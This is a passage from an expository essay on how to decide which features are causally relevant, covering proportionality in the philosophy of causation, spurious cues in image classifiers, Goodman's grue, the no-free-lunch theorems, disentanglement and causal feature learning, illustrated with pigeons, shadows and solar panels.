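Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality, as Woodward defined it in 2010, gives no reason to prefer red to scarlet. She considers a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. Changing the target from scarlet to cyan stops Sophie pecking, and changing it back makes her peck again. Every change in the cause goes with a change in the effect, just as with red and not-red. We can always construct such a variable by pairing the exact state that came before the effect with one exact state that would have prevented it.

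McDonald replies that a variable has to cover all the relevant possibilities. A target could be beige or olive green, so scarlet/cyan does not qualify. It would qualify if the target came from a factory that made targets only in those two colours, and it would then be as good as red/not-red. Woodward's revised condition gives a similar result, since scarlet/cyan omits how Sophie responds to any other colour.

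A variable can also cover too many possibilities, as Franklin-Hall shows. Suppose Sophie also pecks when somebody gives her food, tickles her chin or electrically stimulates her cerebellum. A variable with the values "red target, food, tickling or stimulation" and "none of these" covers more possibilities than red/not-red, so it should be better, but no scientist would explain a peck that way. Similarly, ecologists explain a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes, not by "more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or influenza, or an earthquake".

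Also requiring stability does not solve the problem. A red target works only if there is enough light to see it, and food may work only if its smell can reach the bird. Franklin-Hall writes each of these conditions into the variable, which becomes "red target in good light, or food with enough moving air, or ...". No change in background conditions can break the relation, because the variable already includes them all. Stability is therefore a useful test of a cue only if something limits which variables we can define.

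Philosophers have proposed several limits:

- Yablo (2003) would trade proportionality off against *naturalness*, the degree to which a property marks a real division in the world. But suppose trainers have taught a pigeon to peck at red and at yellow, and physicists then discover that all red or yellow things, and only those, reflect a special kind of photon that pigeons cannot detect. "Red or yellow" would become a more natural property without becoming a better explanation of the peck. *Part II* credits this objection to Verónica Gómez Sánchez.
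- Woodward would use separate variables for things that work through different pathways and that we can change independently. Colour affects Sophie through her eyes and tickling through her skin, so they should not share a variable. This is close to scientific practice, but it requires a way of counting pathways.
- Thomas Blanchard (2020) points out that shades exclude one another, since a target cannot be scarlet and crimson all over, while somebody can tickle Sophie as she looks at something red. Moving from scarlet to red therefore adds possibilities of a different kind from those that tickling adds.

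*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* (Fang and Zhang, 2024) shows that Blanchard's distinction depends on wording. If we replace "red or tickled" with "red, or tickled without red", the variable takes the same value in every situation, but its two parts now exclude each other.

### Grouping states by their effects

Fang and Zhang's own account uses a rule from causal feature learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to learn such variables from data such as images. It begins with a set of basic states. For Sophie these could be hues, numbered from 0 to 360 degrees. Each state x has a definite effect on Y, given by the distribution P(Y | do(x)). The rule puts two states in the same group exactly when their effects are the same:

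x₁ ~ x₂ if and only if P(Y = y | do(x₁)) = P(Y = y | do(x₂)) for every value y.

Each group then becomes one value of the cause variable. Sophie pecks with probability 1 at every red hue and with probability 0 at every other hue, so the rule produces two groups, red and not-red.

A group has a *determinate* effect if all the states in it have the same effect, so that it doesn't matter which of them an intervention produces. The rule selects the coarsest grouping in which every group has a determinate effect. Dividing red into scarlet and other reds would keep the effects determinate but draw a distinction that makes no difference to pecking. The variable scarlet/not-scarlet fails because "not scarlet" includes both crimson, which makes Sophie peck, and cyan, which doesn't. Total cholesterol also groups together states with different effects.

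Averages can conceal this defect. In an example from Shapiro and Sober (2007), a coarse state takes two forms equally often. The effect has a probability of 0.3 under one form and 0.9 under the other, for an average of 0.6. If the alternative coarse state also gives 0.6, switching between the two coarse states seems to make no difference. Fang and Zhang reply that this holds only for interventions that produce the two forms in equal proportions. A different mixture would give a different average. Similarly, if an experiment shows no average effect of "a dark patch", it may have mixed kinds of patch with opposite effects.

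The account also uses two definitions to explain why coarser descriptions are better when their effects are determinate. X′ is a *refinement* of X if every value of X′ falls within some value of X, and every value of X contains at least one value of X′. Scarlet/cyan is a refinement of red/not-red, because scarlet falls within red and cyan within not-red. Scarlet/crimson is not a refinement of red/not-red, because neither of its values falls within not-red. X is a *determinate cause* of Y if every value of X has a determinate effect on Y and at least two values have different effects.

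**Theorem.** If X is a determinate cause of Y, then every refinement of X is also a determinate cause of Y.

**Proof.** Let X′ be a refinement of X. Any value x′ of X′ falls within some value x of X. All the states in x have the same effect on Y, so all the states in x′ have that effect too, and x′ has a determinate effect. Since X is a determinate cause, it has two values x₁ and x₂ with different effects. Each contains a value of X′; call these x₁′ and x₂′. The effect of x₁′ is the same as that of x₁, and the effect of x₂′ is the same as that of x₂, so x₁′ and x₂′ have different effects. X′ therefore meets both conditions. ∎

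It follows that if red/not-red is a determinate cause of pecking, then so are scarlet/cyan, crimson/amber and every other refinement. The reverse does not hold. If trainers had taught Sophie to peck only at scarlet, scarlet/cyan would still be a determinate cause, but red/not-red would not, because scarlet and crimson would have different effects. The claim about red is therefore more informative than the claim about scarlet and cyan, which is Fang and Zhang's answer to Franklin-Hall's first example.

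### The result depends on the chosen possibilities

The rule sorts only the states in the set, so its result depends on which states were chosen. Fang and Zhang accept this. If the set contains only colours, red/not-red is the proportional variable, but if it also includes tickling, "red or tickled" is proportional, and they see nothing wrong with that. They think the original story tacitly assumes nobody is tickling the bird. They also acknowledge that the choice of basic states may involve "some convention or decision".

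This answers the objection about tickling but leaves designers with a choice that the rule doesn't settle. Case C, where a shadow lowers a solar panel's output, shows how much that choice matters. Suppose the panel produces 300 watts in full sun and 60 watts when something blocks direct sunlight. A van or a tree may cast a shadow on the panel or on the ground beside it. A camera films the scene, and we want to describe what lowers the output.

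"Dark pixels at these coordinates" is a poor candidate. Darkening the pixels in the photograph has no effect on the panel. Even if the phrase describes what the camera is recording, it is too broad, because it covers both a shaded panel and a sunlit panel that the camera has underexposed, and these have different outputs. It is also too specific about position. If somebody turns the camera slightly, the shaded panel appears at other coordinates, but its output is still 60 watts.

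"A shadow on the panel" is a much better feature. The van's shadow and the tree's shadow both reduce the output to 60 watts, so it doesn't matter which one is there. "A shadow somewhere in the picture" is too general, because it includes shadows that fall on the grass.

"Something that blocks light" is too general for the same reason, since the van blocks light even when its shadow misses the panel. We could narrow the phrase to "something that blocks direct sunlight from the cells". If only vans and trees can do this, the new phrase groups the same states as "a shadow on the panel", and the rule doesn't favor either. But suppose we include winter, when snow on the glass also reduces the output to 60 watts. "No shadow" now includes both a clear panel and a snow-covered one, which have different outputs. The proportional variable is therefore whether anything blocks direct sunlight from the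 cells. A system that had learned to look for shadows would be right all summer but start making mistakes at the first snowfall, even though shade still affected the output in the same way.

The right level of detail also depends on how the effect is described. Two groups are enough if the target is "normal or low output", but if the target is the exact number of watts, the rule has to separate light shade from deep shade. It may also have to include which part of the panel is shaded, because many panels connect their cells in series, so a narrow shadow across one cell can reduce the output by more than its area would suggest. In *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question*, Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024) argue that the existing account of proportionality does not settle how finely we should describe an effect once we have chosen the cause.

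### Where the comparison does not apply

The rule groups causes by their effects, so it gives no useful grouping when the cue does not cause the target. In case A, for example, changing the shadow never changes whether a vehicle is there. P(vehicle | do(x)) is then the same for every kind of dark patch and for no patch, so the rule puts them all in one group. Designing a detector requires knowing which details of the patch make it good evidence of a vehicle, and grouping by the effects of interventions doesn't identify those details.

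We could instead choose the detector's answer as the effect, since changing the picture does change the answer. But if the basic states are whole pictures, the rule puts all the pictures that get the answer "vehicle" in one group and the rest in another. This grouping only reproduces the detector's own classification, so it doesn't tell us whether the detector relied on the shadow, the wheels or the road.

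Proportionality also doesn't help us choose between distinct cues. Franklin-Hall separates *vertical* comparisons, between coarser and finer descriptions of the same thing, from *horizontal* ones, between things that can vary independently. Describing a car's speed as 50 miles per hour or as over 30 is a vertical choice, because the first description implies the second. A wet road and an angry driver are horizontal alternatives, because either can occur without the other. "A shadow" and "a van's shadow" differ vertically, but a vehicle's shadow and its shape differ horizontally. A car's shape can be visible when its shadow isn't, and a dark patch can appear on the road with no car above it.

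Yablo considers what would happen if we extended his tests to horizontal rivals, so that a cause had to screen off every other candidate and none of them could screen it off. He calls this *superproportionality* and argues that it would eliminate far too many causes. Suppose there is an even chance that any candidate screens off any other, and that these chances are independent. A candidate then survives a given rival with probability 1/4, since it must screen off the rival and the rival must fail to screen it off. With n candidates, the probability that none survives is

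(1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ.

This is about 56% for two candidates and 98% for five. Yablo admits that the assumptions are crude, but the same problem can arise without them. Suppose a vehicle detector answers "vehicle" whenever it finds either the right shape or the right shadow, and a picture contains both. Either would have been enough without the other. Each therefore screens off the other, so by the extended test neither caused the answer.

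A correlated cue can look proportional even when it has no effect. *Part II* discusses a coin that makes a certain sound when it hits the floor. The sound depends on the coin's size and shape, but coins of different values usually differ in size and shape, so this coin would probably have sounded different if its value had been different. The sound therefore seems to depend on the value. Intervening on the value shows that it doesn't. If the government changes the coin's official value and leaves the metal alone, the sound stays the same. The mast's shadow in case B is like the coin's value, and we have to rule it out as a cause before asking how much detail to include in its description.

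The right level of detail can also depend on the target. Hitchcock points out that the picture's weight affects not only whether it falls but also the cost of shipping and whether somebody can lift it. "More than 20 pounds" is enough detail for the hook but not for the shipping cost, so it makes more sense to keep one variable for the exact weight than to create a new one for each effect. Woodward agrees that considering several effects together can require a finer description, and suggests applying proportionality to groups of variables instead of to one cause and one effect at a time. A shadow's outline makes no difference to the solar panel if the whole panel is in shade, but it may help a system distinguish a van from a tree, so a designer who discards the outline because the panel doesn't require it may need it later for another task.

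### What people do

Psychologists have done little to test whether ordinary causal judgements follow proportionality. When Woodward surveyed the evidence in 2021, he knew of no experiment that had asked people to compare "the red colour made her peck" with "the scarlet colour made her peck". The only related experiments he knew of were by Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng (2000), who found that considerations like proportionality strongly influenced people's judgements, though they did not use the word. Woodward recommends asking people to rate how strong a causal relation is, because a choice between true and false would not capture differences of degree.

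David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, ask whether it can be reasonable to choose a coarser description than proportionality recommends. They compare this to lossy compression, which makes a file smaller by discarding some information. Suppose Sophie pecks at scarlet 99% of the time and at crimson 97% of the time. Fang and Zhang's rule separates the two shades because their effects differ slightly. Someone who only wants to know roughly when she will peck could reasonably ignore the difference and say "red", but someone betting on thousands of pecks might prefer the longer description because of the two-percentage-point difference.

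## Whether relevance can be defined without human priors

To apply the theories of causation in the last two sections, people have to choose the range of changes a link must survive (for stability) and the set of possibilities to compare (for proportionality). A formal definition could avoid such choices if it identified the relevant features from the data and the target alone. Machine-learning researchers have written several definitions of relevant and irrelevant features, but the ones below either assume which features are relevant or give an answer that designers would not accept.

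### What the formal definitions assume

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* represents a task as a mapping from input features to target features. Its definition of a spurious correlation depends on which inputs are relevant to solving the task "in the intended way", but the mapping doesn't determine which inputs those are. In the example of the lake behind the birds, sorting by body and sorting by habitat can use the same pictures and the same two labels, so somebody has to know which sorting is intended before applying the definition.

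Ye and colleagues define spurious attributes without mentioning intentions, calling an attribute spurious if it is "non-predictive" of the label. This can't be literally true of the training data, because they also say that models learn spurious attributes when these correlate strongly with the label. In the mast example (case B), 65% of the pictures with the shadow contain a vehicle, compared with 12% of those without it, so the shadow is predictive. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a spurious correlation can even be perfect. Ye and colleagues remark that spurious correlations tend to change when real-world data shift. We could therefore repair the definition by requiring only that the attribute fail to predict the label in other data, but then we would need to know which other data count.

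*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) uses only probabilities to define a nuisance for a task y as a variable n that affects the input x but is independent of y. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, so independence means I(y; n) = 0.

This definition has a real advantage, which is that nobody has to list the nuisances. Suppose a network computes a representation z from the input on the way to its answer. The representation is *sufficient* if it keeps all the information that the input contains about y, and *minimal* if it keeps as little information about the input as a sufficient representation can. Achille and Soatto prove that if z is sufficient and a nuisance affects it only through the input, then

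I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y).

The right-hand side is the information the representation z contains beyond what the task needs. As a designer reduces this excess towards zero, z loses its information about every nuisance, including those nobody has thought of.

However, a shadow that correlates with vehicles is not a nuisance by this definition. The mast's shadow carries about 0.19 bits of information about whether a vehicle is present, out of 0.83 bits of uncertainty. The vehicle's own shadow (case A) isn't a nuisance either, so the definition doesn't distinguish between the two shadows. If the mast's shadow helps identify vehicles that the rest of the picture leaves in doubt, a sufficient representation has to keep it.

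The definition may not determine whether to keep a cue that adds no information about the label beyond what the rest of the picture provides. In the toy problem with stars and moons, one representation could record only the shape and another only the location. If there are equal numbers of stars and moons, each representation contains exactly one bit and determines the label in every training picture. Both are therefore sufficient and minimal, but only the shape representation still works when the shapes move.

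Achille and Soatto also prove that, when y takes discrete values, we can always write the input as x = f(y, n) for some n that is independent of y. But n need not correspond to anything in the scene, so this result does not give a general way to split an input into relevant and irrelevant parts. For example, suppose n is a random number between 0 and 1, and the picture gets a dark patch if there is a vehicle and n is below 0.65, or if there is no vehicle and n is below 0.12. This reproduces the correlation between the mast's shadow and vehicles, and would do so equally well if the vehicles were casting the shadows. The nuisance in this decomposition is the random number, and neither the mast nor the site appears in it.

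If we changed the collection so that masts were as common at quiet sites as at busy ones, the mast's shadow would be independent of vehicles. The definition would then treat the shadow as a nuisance and exclude it, as designers want. So the definition works once somebody has chosen the right probability distribution.

### Grue

Any finite set of examples fits many rules that disagree about new cases, so a preference for one of those rules has to come from something other than the data. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in the 1950s with an invented colour word, and *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) applies his argument to machine learning.

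Something is *grue* if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These emeralds fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalizations make different predictions about emeralds after t. Most people think the examples support only the first, and Goodman asked why.

We can define a similar word for the vehicle detector, using place instead of time. A picture is *vehiculous* if it shows a vehicle at one of the training sites or a mast's shadow at any other site. A system that detects vehiculous pictures will correctly classify every training picture and every test picture from the same sites.

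It is tempting to reject grue because its definition mentions a particular time. But whether a definition has to mention a time depends on which words we start with. Let *bleen* mean blue before t or green after it. People who grew up speaking of grue and bleen could define our words like this:

- Green means grue before t or bleen after it.
- Blue means bleen before t or grue after it.

For speakers whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" has to mention a time. Swapping the basic words in this way also defeats the suggestion that a legitimate predicate shouldn't need other predicates to define it, and the preference for shorter definitions, since "green" is short only in a language that already has the word.

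Goodman concluded that the only reason to prefer green is its *entrenchment*, meaning that people have long used it to classify things and justify predictions. Buckner points out that this may be only a historical accident. If entrenchment is what makes a feature relevant, relevance depends on human priors by definition.

W. V. Quine argued in 1969 that people see green things as similar because evolution shaped their senses, and noticing green things helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In his view, this record of success gives us some reason to trust our sense of similarity.

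This explains why humans notice green, but it doesn't solve Goodman's problem. Before t, an animal that responded to grue things would have behaved exactly like one that responded to green things, so natural selection could not have favoured one over the other. The answer is also little help with subjects that made no difference to our ancestors, such as protein folding. Quine himself expected mature sciences to gradually abandon the inherited sense of similarity and keep whichever predicates served their best-confirmed theories. Buckner infers that Quine's argument leaves open whether features humans can't perceive could also support good predictions.

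### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved a group of results about learning algorithms that have a similar moral. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with bowls of oatmeal, which a learner has to classify as tasty or not by their temperature, colour and smell. A smaller version of their example will do for the vehicle detector. Suppose a picture has only two features, a car's shape and a dark patch, and each can be present or absent. In the training pictures the two always occur together, and the label is "vehicle" if both are present and "no vehicle" if neither is. The learner has never seen a picture with only one of them. There are four possible truths about those unseen pictures:

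| Shape without patch | Patch without shape | Mistakes if the detector goes by shape | Mistakes if it goes by the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | No vehicle | 0 | 2 |
| No vehicle | Vehicle | 2 | 0 |
| Vehicle | Vehicle | 1 | 1 |
| No vehicle | No vehicle | 1 | 1 |

Each detector makes no mistakes under one of the four possible truths, one mistake under two of them and two mistakes under the other. If all four are equally likely, each detector has an expected error rate of 1/2, the same as guessing, and so does any other rule the learner could have chosen.

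The general theorem for two labels has the same form. For every learning algorithm, the expected error is 1/2, provided that we

- count only inputs that were not in the training set,
- count every wrong answer as equally bad, and
- average over all possible relations between inputs and labels, giving each the same weight.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In cross-validation, for instance, a designer trains several algorithms on part of the data and keeps the one that does best on the rest. In his view, this has no more justification than keeping the one that does worst.

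Satosi Watanabe's "theorem of the ugly duckling" (1969), which Sterkenburg and Grünwald mention as a precursor, applies the idea to similarity. Suppose we treat every possible set of objects as a property that its members share. With n objects, any two of them belong together to exactly 2ⁿ⁻² sets, so an ugly duckling shares as many properties with a swan as two swans share with each other. To say that the swans are more alike, we have to give some properties more weight than others, and counting shared properties gives us no reason to do so.

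### Replies to the sceptical reading

The third condition of the theorem is much stronger than it looks. If all labellings of the unseen pictures are equally likely, each unseen picture has a 50% chance of containing a vehicle, whatever the training pictures were like. Critics of Wolpert and Schaffer pointed this out in 1995 and said it defined a universe "in which learning is impossible". All learners therefore do equally badly there. Some other ways of weighting the possibilities give the same result, but only if they keep a certain symmetry.

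Wolpert replied that anyone who rejects equal weights has to justify some other weighting, and that as many weightings favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this argument makes the same assumption at a higher level, because it gives equal weight to the weightings. They add that Wolpert also has to justify equal weights, and has not done so. They doubt that it makes sense to assign objective probabilities to "learning situations" at all.

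They accept a weaker conclusion that doesn't depend on weights. Any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm therefore has an *inductive bias*, meaning that it favours some rules over others for reasons that aren't in the data.

But many standard methods don't work from data alone. They also take a *model*, which for this purpose is a set F of candidate rules that the user supplies. Empirical risk minimization, the method of choosing the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training data, is one of these. If F is finite and the n examples are independent draws from one distribution, then the expected error of the chosen rule on new draws exceeds that of the best rule in F by at most

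√(ln|F| / 2n).

With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 examples, this is about 1.9 percentage points. Choosing the rule with the most mistakes leads just as reliably to the worst rule in F. So, relative to any given F, there is a good reason to choose the rule with the fewest mistakes instead.

This defends machine learning against the claim that all methods are equally good, but it doesn't tell us which cues are relevant. The guarantee covers only new pictures from the same distribution as the training pictures, and the mast's shadow causes trouble at sites where the distribution is different. If "go by shape" and "go by the patch" are both in F and always agree in training, the guarantee doesn't favour either. It also gives no reason to think that F contains a good rule. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) states the general position that a method can be justified relative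 to a model, but no model has an absolute justification.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that justifying the choice of F takes further assumptions that also need justifying, which leads back to the original problem of induction. They take some comfort from the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, who argue that David Hume made a logical slip in raising that problem. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as "nature is uniform". A designer who expects car shapes to be a better guide than masts at new sites relies on ordinary beliefs about cars and masts. Those beliefs may be wrong, but people can check them without first justifying induction in general.

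### Separating the factors first

Designers could perhaps postpone deciding which features are relevant. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review, noted that it is often hard to know in advance which features will matter for a task. It recommended separating as many of the factors behind the data as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. Each later task could then use whichever factors it required. From roadside pictures, a system might learn one number for the vehicle's position and another for the sun's height, without labels for either. Researchers call this *unsupervised disentanglement*. In a disentangled representation, changing one underlying factor changes only one component.

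Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that it is impossible to recover the separate factors behind a set of pictures from the pictures alone without further assumptions. Suppose the pictures are generated from at least two independent factors, z₁, ..., z_d, with a joint density. Then infinitely many one-to-one functions turn these factors into new variables that have the same joint distribution, but each depend on every original factor almost everywhere. If we adjust the generating process to match, the new variables produce pictures with the same distribution as before. A method given only the pictures can't tell the two sets of variables apart, so its representation must be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

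The simplest example has two factors with independent standard normal distributions. Let z₁ be the vehicle's position and z₂ the sun's height, both on suitable scales, and define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Then u and v are also independent and standard normal, although each mixes position with height. The same formulas recover the original factors from u and v, with z₁ = (u + v)/√2 and z₂ = (u − v)/√2. As with green and grue, each pair can be defined as a mixture of the other. Normal distributions make the example easy because rotating them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, but the theorem also covers distributions without that symmetry, such as uniform ones.

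Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods and 50 random seeds for each setting. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels for the true factors. They also did not find that disentangled representations reduced the number of examples needed for later tasks.

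Disentanglement may still be possible in practice, because the theorem concerns arbitrary ways of generating data, while real data may have structure that a suitable bias could exploit. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, stresses that assumptions about the model are not enough unless they match how the data arose.

Those assumptions need not specify which features matter. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) reviews proofs that researchers can recover the factors using altered copies of each input, sequences over time, or interventions. To see why interventions help, suppose a second camera covers a longer stretch of road, which raises the variance of the vehicle's position from 1 to 4 and changes nothing else. Position and height are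 still independent, but u and v now have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Apart from relabelling or rescaling, the original factors are the only linear combinations that are independent in both sets of pictures.

Newer theorems need less help from the experimenter:

- *Beyond identifiability* (2026) studies linear causal models and allows interventions that change several unknown factors at once. It also aims to use few environments relative to the number of factors.
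- *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) does not require interventions on single factors, but the causal mechanisms must change enough from one environment to another.
- *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) weakens the conditions on interventions further, at the price of a weaker guarantee, which separates blocks of factors from one another.

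All of these use changes in the world to replace some of the information that people would otherwise have to supply, but they still rely on an assumption about those changes. If moving to the second camera had altered u alone, the same reasoning would have picked out u and v as the real factors. Correctly separating the mast's shadow from the vehicle also doesn't determine which of them the designers want the system to report.

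### Features that come from the instrument

Image networks use some patterns that people can't see, and experiments suggest that some of these help to predict the labels of ordinary photographs. Buckner argues that a predictive pattern may be an *artefact*, a third category besides noise, which predicts nothing, and real properties of the scene. An instrument and the world create an artefact together.

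Lens flare, for example, appears in a photograph as bright streaks and discs that give useful information about the position and strength of the light sources. But a person standing in the scene would not see the discs, and their appearance depends as much on the diameter and filtering of the lens as on the lights. They don't mislead us, because we know where they come from.

Buckner's other example comes from his time living in Germany. He often cycled through a forest where sunlight flickering through the trees set off a migraine aura, a jagged arc that spreads across the field of vision. This happened nowhere else while he lived there. The aura was a perfect predictor of being in that forest on a sunny day, but nobody would call it a property of the forest, because his visual system produced it in response to the light.

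An artefact can become a good source of evidence once people understand it. The horn of a passing train seems to drop in pitch because the train's motion relative to the listener changes, though a naive listener might think the horn itself had changed. Weather forecasters use this effect, the Doppler shift, to calculate the speed of rain from the change in frequency of a reflected radar signal.

A feature isn't an artefact just because humans can't perceive it. Many birds have a type of colour receptor that humans lack, and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Those contrasts may help explain why a mating display succeeds, but a biologist who considered only features visible to humans would miss them.

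Buckner proposes three strategies for telling artefacts from other features.

Buckner suggests classifying the patterns that image networks detect and working out which design choices produce each class. Researchers did something similar with the faint checkerboard patterns that image-generating networks used to produce. They traced these to an interaction between the data and the step size of one operation in the network, and then found ways to reduce them.

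Sociologists can't fully trust any one kind of survey, so they ask the same question in several ways and give more credence to an answer that recurs. They call this *triangulation*. Likewise, a feature that appears in many differently designed networks is less likely to be a product of one design. But as Buckner acknowledges, we have to know which design choices matter before we know what to vary. Triangulation also can't detect a fault that all the networks share. For example, networks trained on the same pictures may all learn to rely on the mast's shadow.

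One test of a pattern is whether people can use it to intervene in the world. Taking migraine medicine would remove the aura without changing anything in the forest. But if biologists could make proteins fold in a chosen way by using a pattern that a network had found in them, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was not just an artefact. Buckner adds that this test may be too strict, because some sciences use patterns that hold across many situations but that nobody can manipulate.

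For this test, we have to ask whether changing a feature affects anything else in the scene, not only whether it changes the target. A shadow passes because shade cools the road, while a lens flare fails. If we asked only about the target, both would fail, because removing a car's shadow does nothing to the car and removing the flare from a photograph does nothing to the sun. But passing the test doesn't make a shadow a good cue for vehicles, and a photographer could still rely on the flare to locate the sun.

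Buckner concedes that what counts as an artefact can depend on the purpose. Information scientists often define artefacts as "unintended" or "undesired" effects of processing. J. J. Abrams wanted the many lens flares in his first *Star Trek* film, to suggest a dazzlingly bright future. By that definition they were not artefacts, but the same flares in a surveillance photograph would be. Whether to remove a flare depends on people's intentions, even though the optics that produce it do not.

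### Three things that people might supply

"Human prior" can refer to at least three inputs: the choice of task, the range of conditions in which the system has to work, and a list of relevant cues. Arguments about whether relevance is subjective are easier to assess if we consider these inputs separately.

A cue can be relevant only to a task. The same photograph can be used to count vehicles, estimate the time of day or inspect a mast, and the mast's shadow is useful for the last two. The pixels don't determine which of these tasks to choose. In principle, a task need not come from humans, since animals' eyes in effect acquired their tasks through evolution. But when people build a system to serve their own ends, they choose the task.

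The range of conditions is also unavoidable, and it includes how much each condition matters. Suppose one detector uses only a vehicle's shape and gets 90% of pictures right everywhere. Another also uses the mast's shadow, and gets 95% right on the original mixture of sites but only 80% elsewhere. If p is the share of its work that comes from the original mixture, the second detector is more accurate overall when

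0.95p + 0.80(1 − p) > 0.90,

which means when p is more than two-thirds. A designer who cared only about the worst conditions would choose the first detector unless the system was never going to leave the original sites. No analysis of the training pictures can supply p. Testing only on a random part of the collection doesn't avoid the choice either, because it amounts to setting p to 1.

Once people have decided how to use the system, facts can settle much of what remains open about which features are relevant. Woodward makes a similar argument about the choice of variables. If a company has agreed where to install its cameras, anybody can visit the sites and see which have masts.

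A list of relevant cues, by contrast, is often unnecessary. Given a task and a weighted range of conditions, we could call a cue relevant if the most accurate detector over that range relies on it. If several detectors tie, as with the stars and moons, the choice between them matters only if someone widens the range. The definition doesn't mention what people think a vehicle looks like, and a cue could count as relevant even if no human had ever noticed it.

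Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes SciNet, a network that found relevant quantities without being given a list of them. Researchers trained it to predict the position of a simulated pendulum from earlier positions, with three internal units in which to summarize the motion. After training, one unit tracked the damping constant and another the spring constant, the two quantities physicists use in the pendulum's equation of motion. The third unit was barely active.

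The researchers could recognize what SciNet had found because they already knew which quantities to compare with its units. Boge worries about cases where researchers lack that knowledge. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the people around him, and researchers often use his name for networks that succeed through shortcuts. Boge calls the opposite case the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", in which a network succeeds by using reliable features that humans have no concept for. A human list of relevant cues would wrongly exclude those features. Without a list, though, people may be unable to tell whether a network is using such features or shortcuts.

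Designers often fall back on a list of cues because they lack data from some of the conditions they care about. They tell the system to ignore masts, for example, because they know that vehicles don't take masts with them. This instruction is a substitute for pictures from other sites, which could show that it was wrong. Designers may also exclude cues without writing a list. A convolutional network can't learn to use location in the stars-and-moons problem, so choosing that architecture rules out that cue even if the designer chose it only for its accuracy. The weaker form of the no-free-lunch result shows that some inductive bias is unavoidable, but this bias need not consist of human opinions about which cues are relevant.

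### What argument can settle

We can answer some of these questions without experiments. Achille and Soatto's definition implies that the mast's shadow is not a nuisance, and more photographs would not change that. We can also show by argument that two people who disagree about the lake behind a bird have different tasks in mind, so collecting more examples of birds would not resolve their disagreement.

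Nobody has found a purely formal reason to reject grue, but people can still judge whether a particular cue will keep working. Mineralogists don't expect emeralds to turn blue because they know that traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal absorb some wavelengths of light and let green through, and they have no evidence that this will change at time t. A sceptic could invent a grue-like version of "absorb" as well. But an engineer asking the narrower question of whether dark patches will accompany vehicles at the next site can answer it by finding out what casts the shadows there and testing the detector on pictures from the site.

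## Building causal features from pixels

An experimenter can group the hues of a target by their effects by showing a pigeon every hue. Grouping pictures this way is much harder, because even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to test. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) showed how ordinary observations can reduce the number of experiments. The rule for grouping states by their effects comes from their method, causal feature learning, which builds features directly from the pixels, so nobody has to list candidate features first.

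The method treats every possible picture as a point in a space, and a feature as a way of dividing that space into groups. For example, "has a dark patch" divides it in two. The target T is the behaviour of something that perceives the picture, such as a neuron firing or a person pressing a button. T is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Hidden variables, written H, can affect the picture, the behaviour or both.

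### Observed pictures and altered pictures

The *observational partition* puts pictures i and j in the same class if the behaviour is equally likely when we observe either of them:

P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j)

The *causal partition* groups pictures by their effects instead, so i and j share a class if

P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j))

Here man(I = i) means setting the pixels to those of picture i without changing the hidden variables. Both kinds of probability are averages over the hidden variables, but the weights differ:

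P(T | I = i) = Σ P(T | i, h) P(h | i)

P(T | man(I = i)) = Σ P(T | i, h) P(h)

As with Cheryl's banana, observing a picture gives information about the hidden circumstances h, but producing it doesn't, so only the first formula uses the probability of h given the picture.

In the paper's main example, a picture may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. One hidden coin, H1, decides whether there is a vertical bar, and another decides whether there is a horizontal one. The behaviour depends on the horizontal bar and on H1, but not on the vertical bar. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that both coins are fair and

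P(T = 1) = 0.1 + 0.4h + 0.3H1,

where h is 1 if the picture has a horizontal bar and 0 if it doesn't.

| Bars in the picture | P(T = 1) when observed | P(T = 1) after manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal only | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.65 |

Someone who observes a vertical bar learns that H1 is 1, which adds 0.3 to the probability. Drawing a vertical bar by hand doesn't affect H1, which is still 1 half the time and so adds 0.15 on average whether or not the picture has a vertical bar. Observation therefore gives four classes and manipulation only two.

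Chalupka and colleagues define the *visual cause*, C, as the variable with one value for each causal class. In this example, C is whether the picture has a horizontal bar. Like the mast's shadow in case B, the vertical bar predicts the target only through a common cause.

### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

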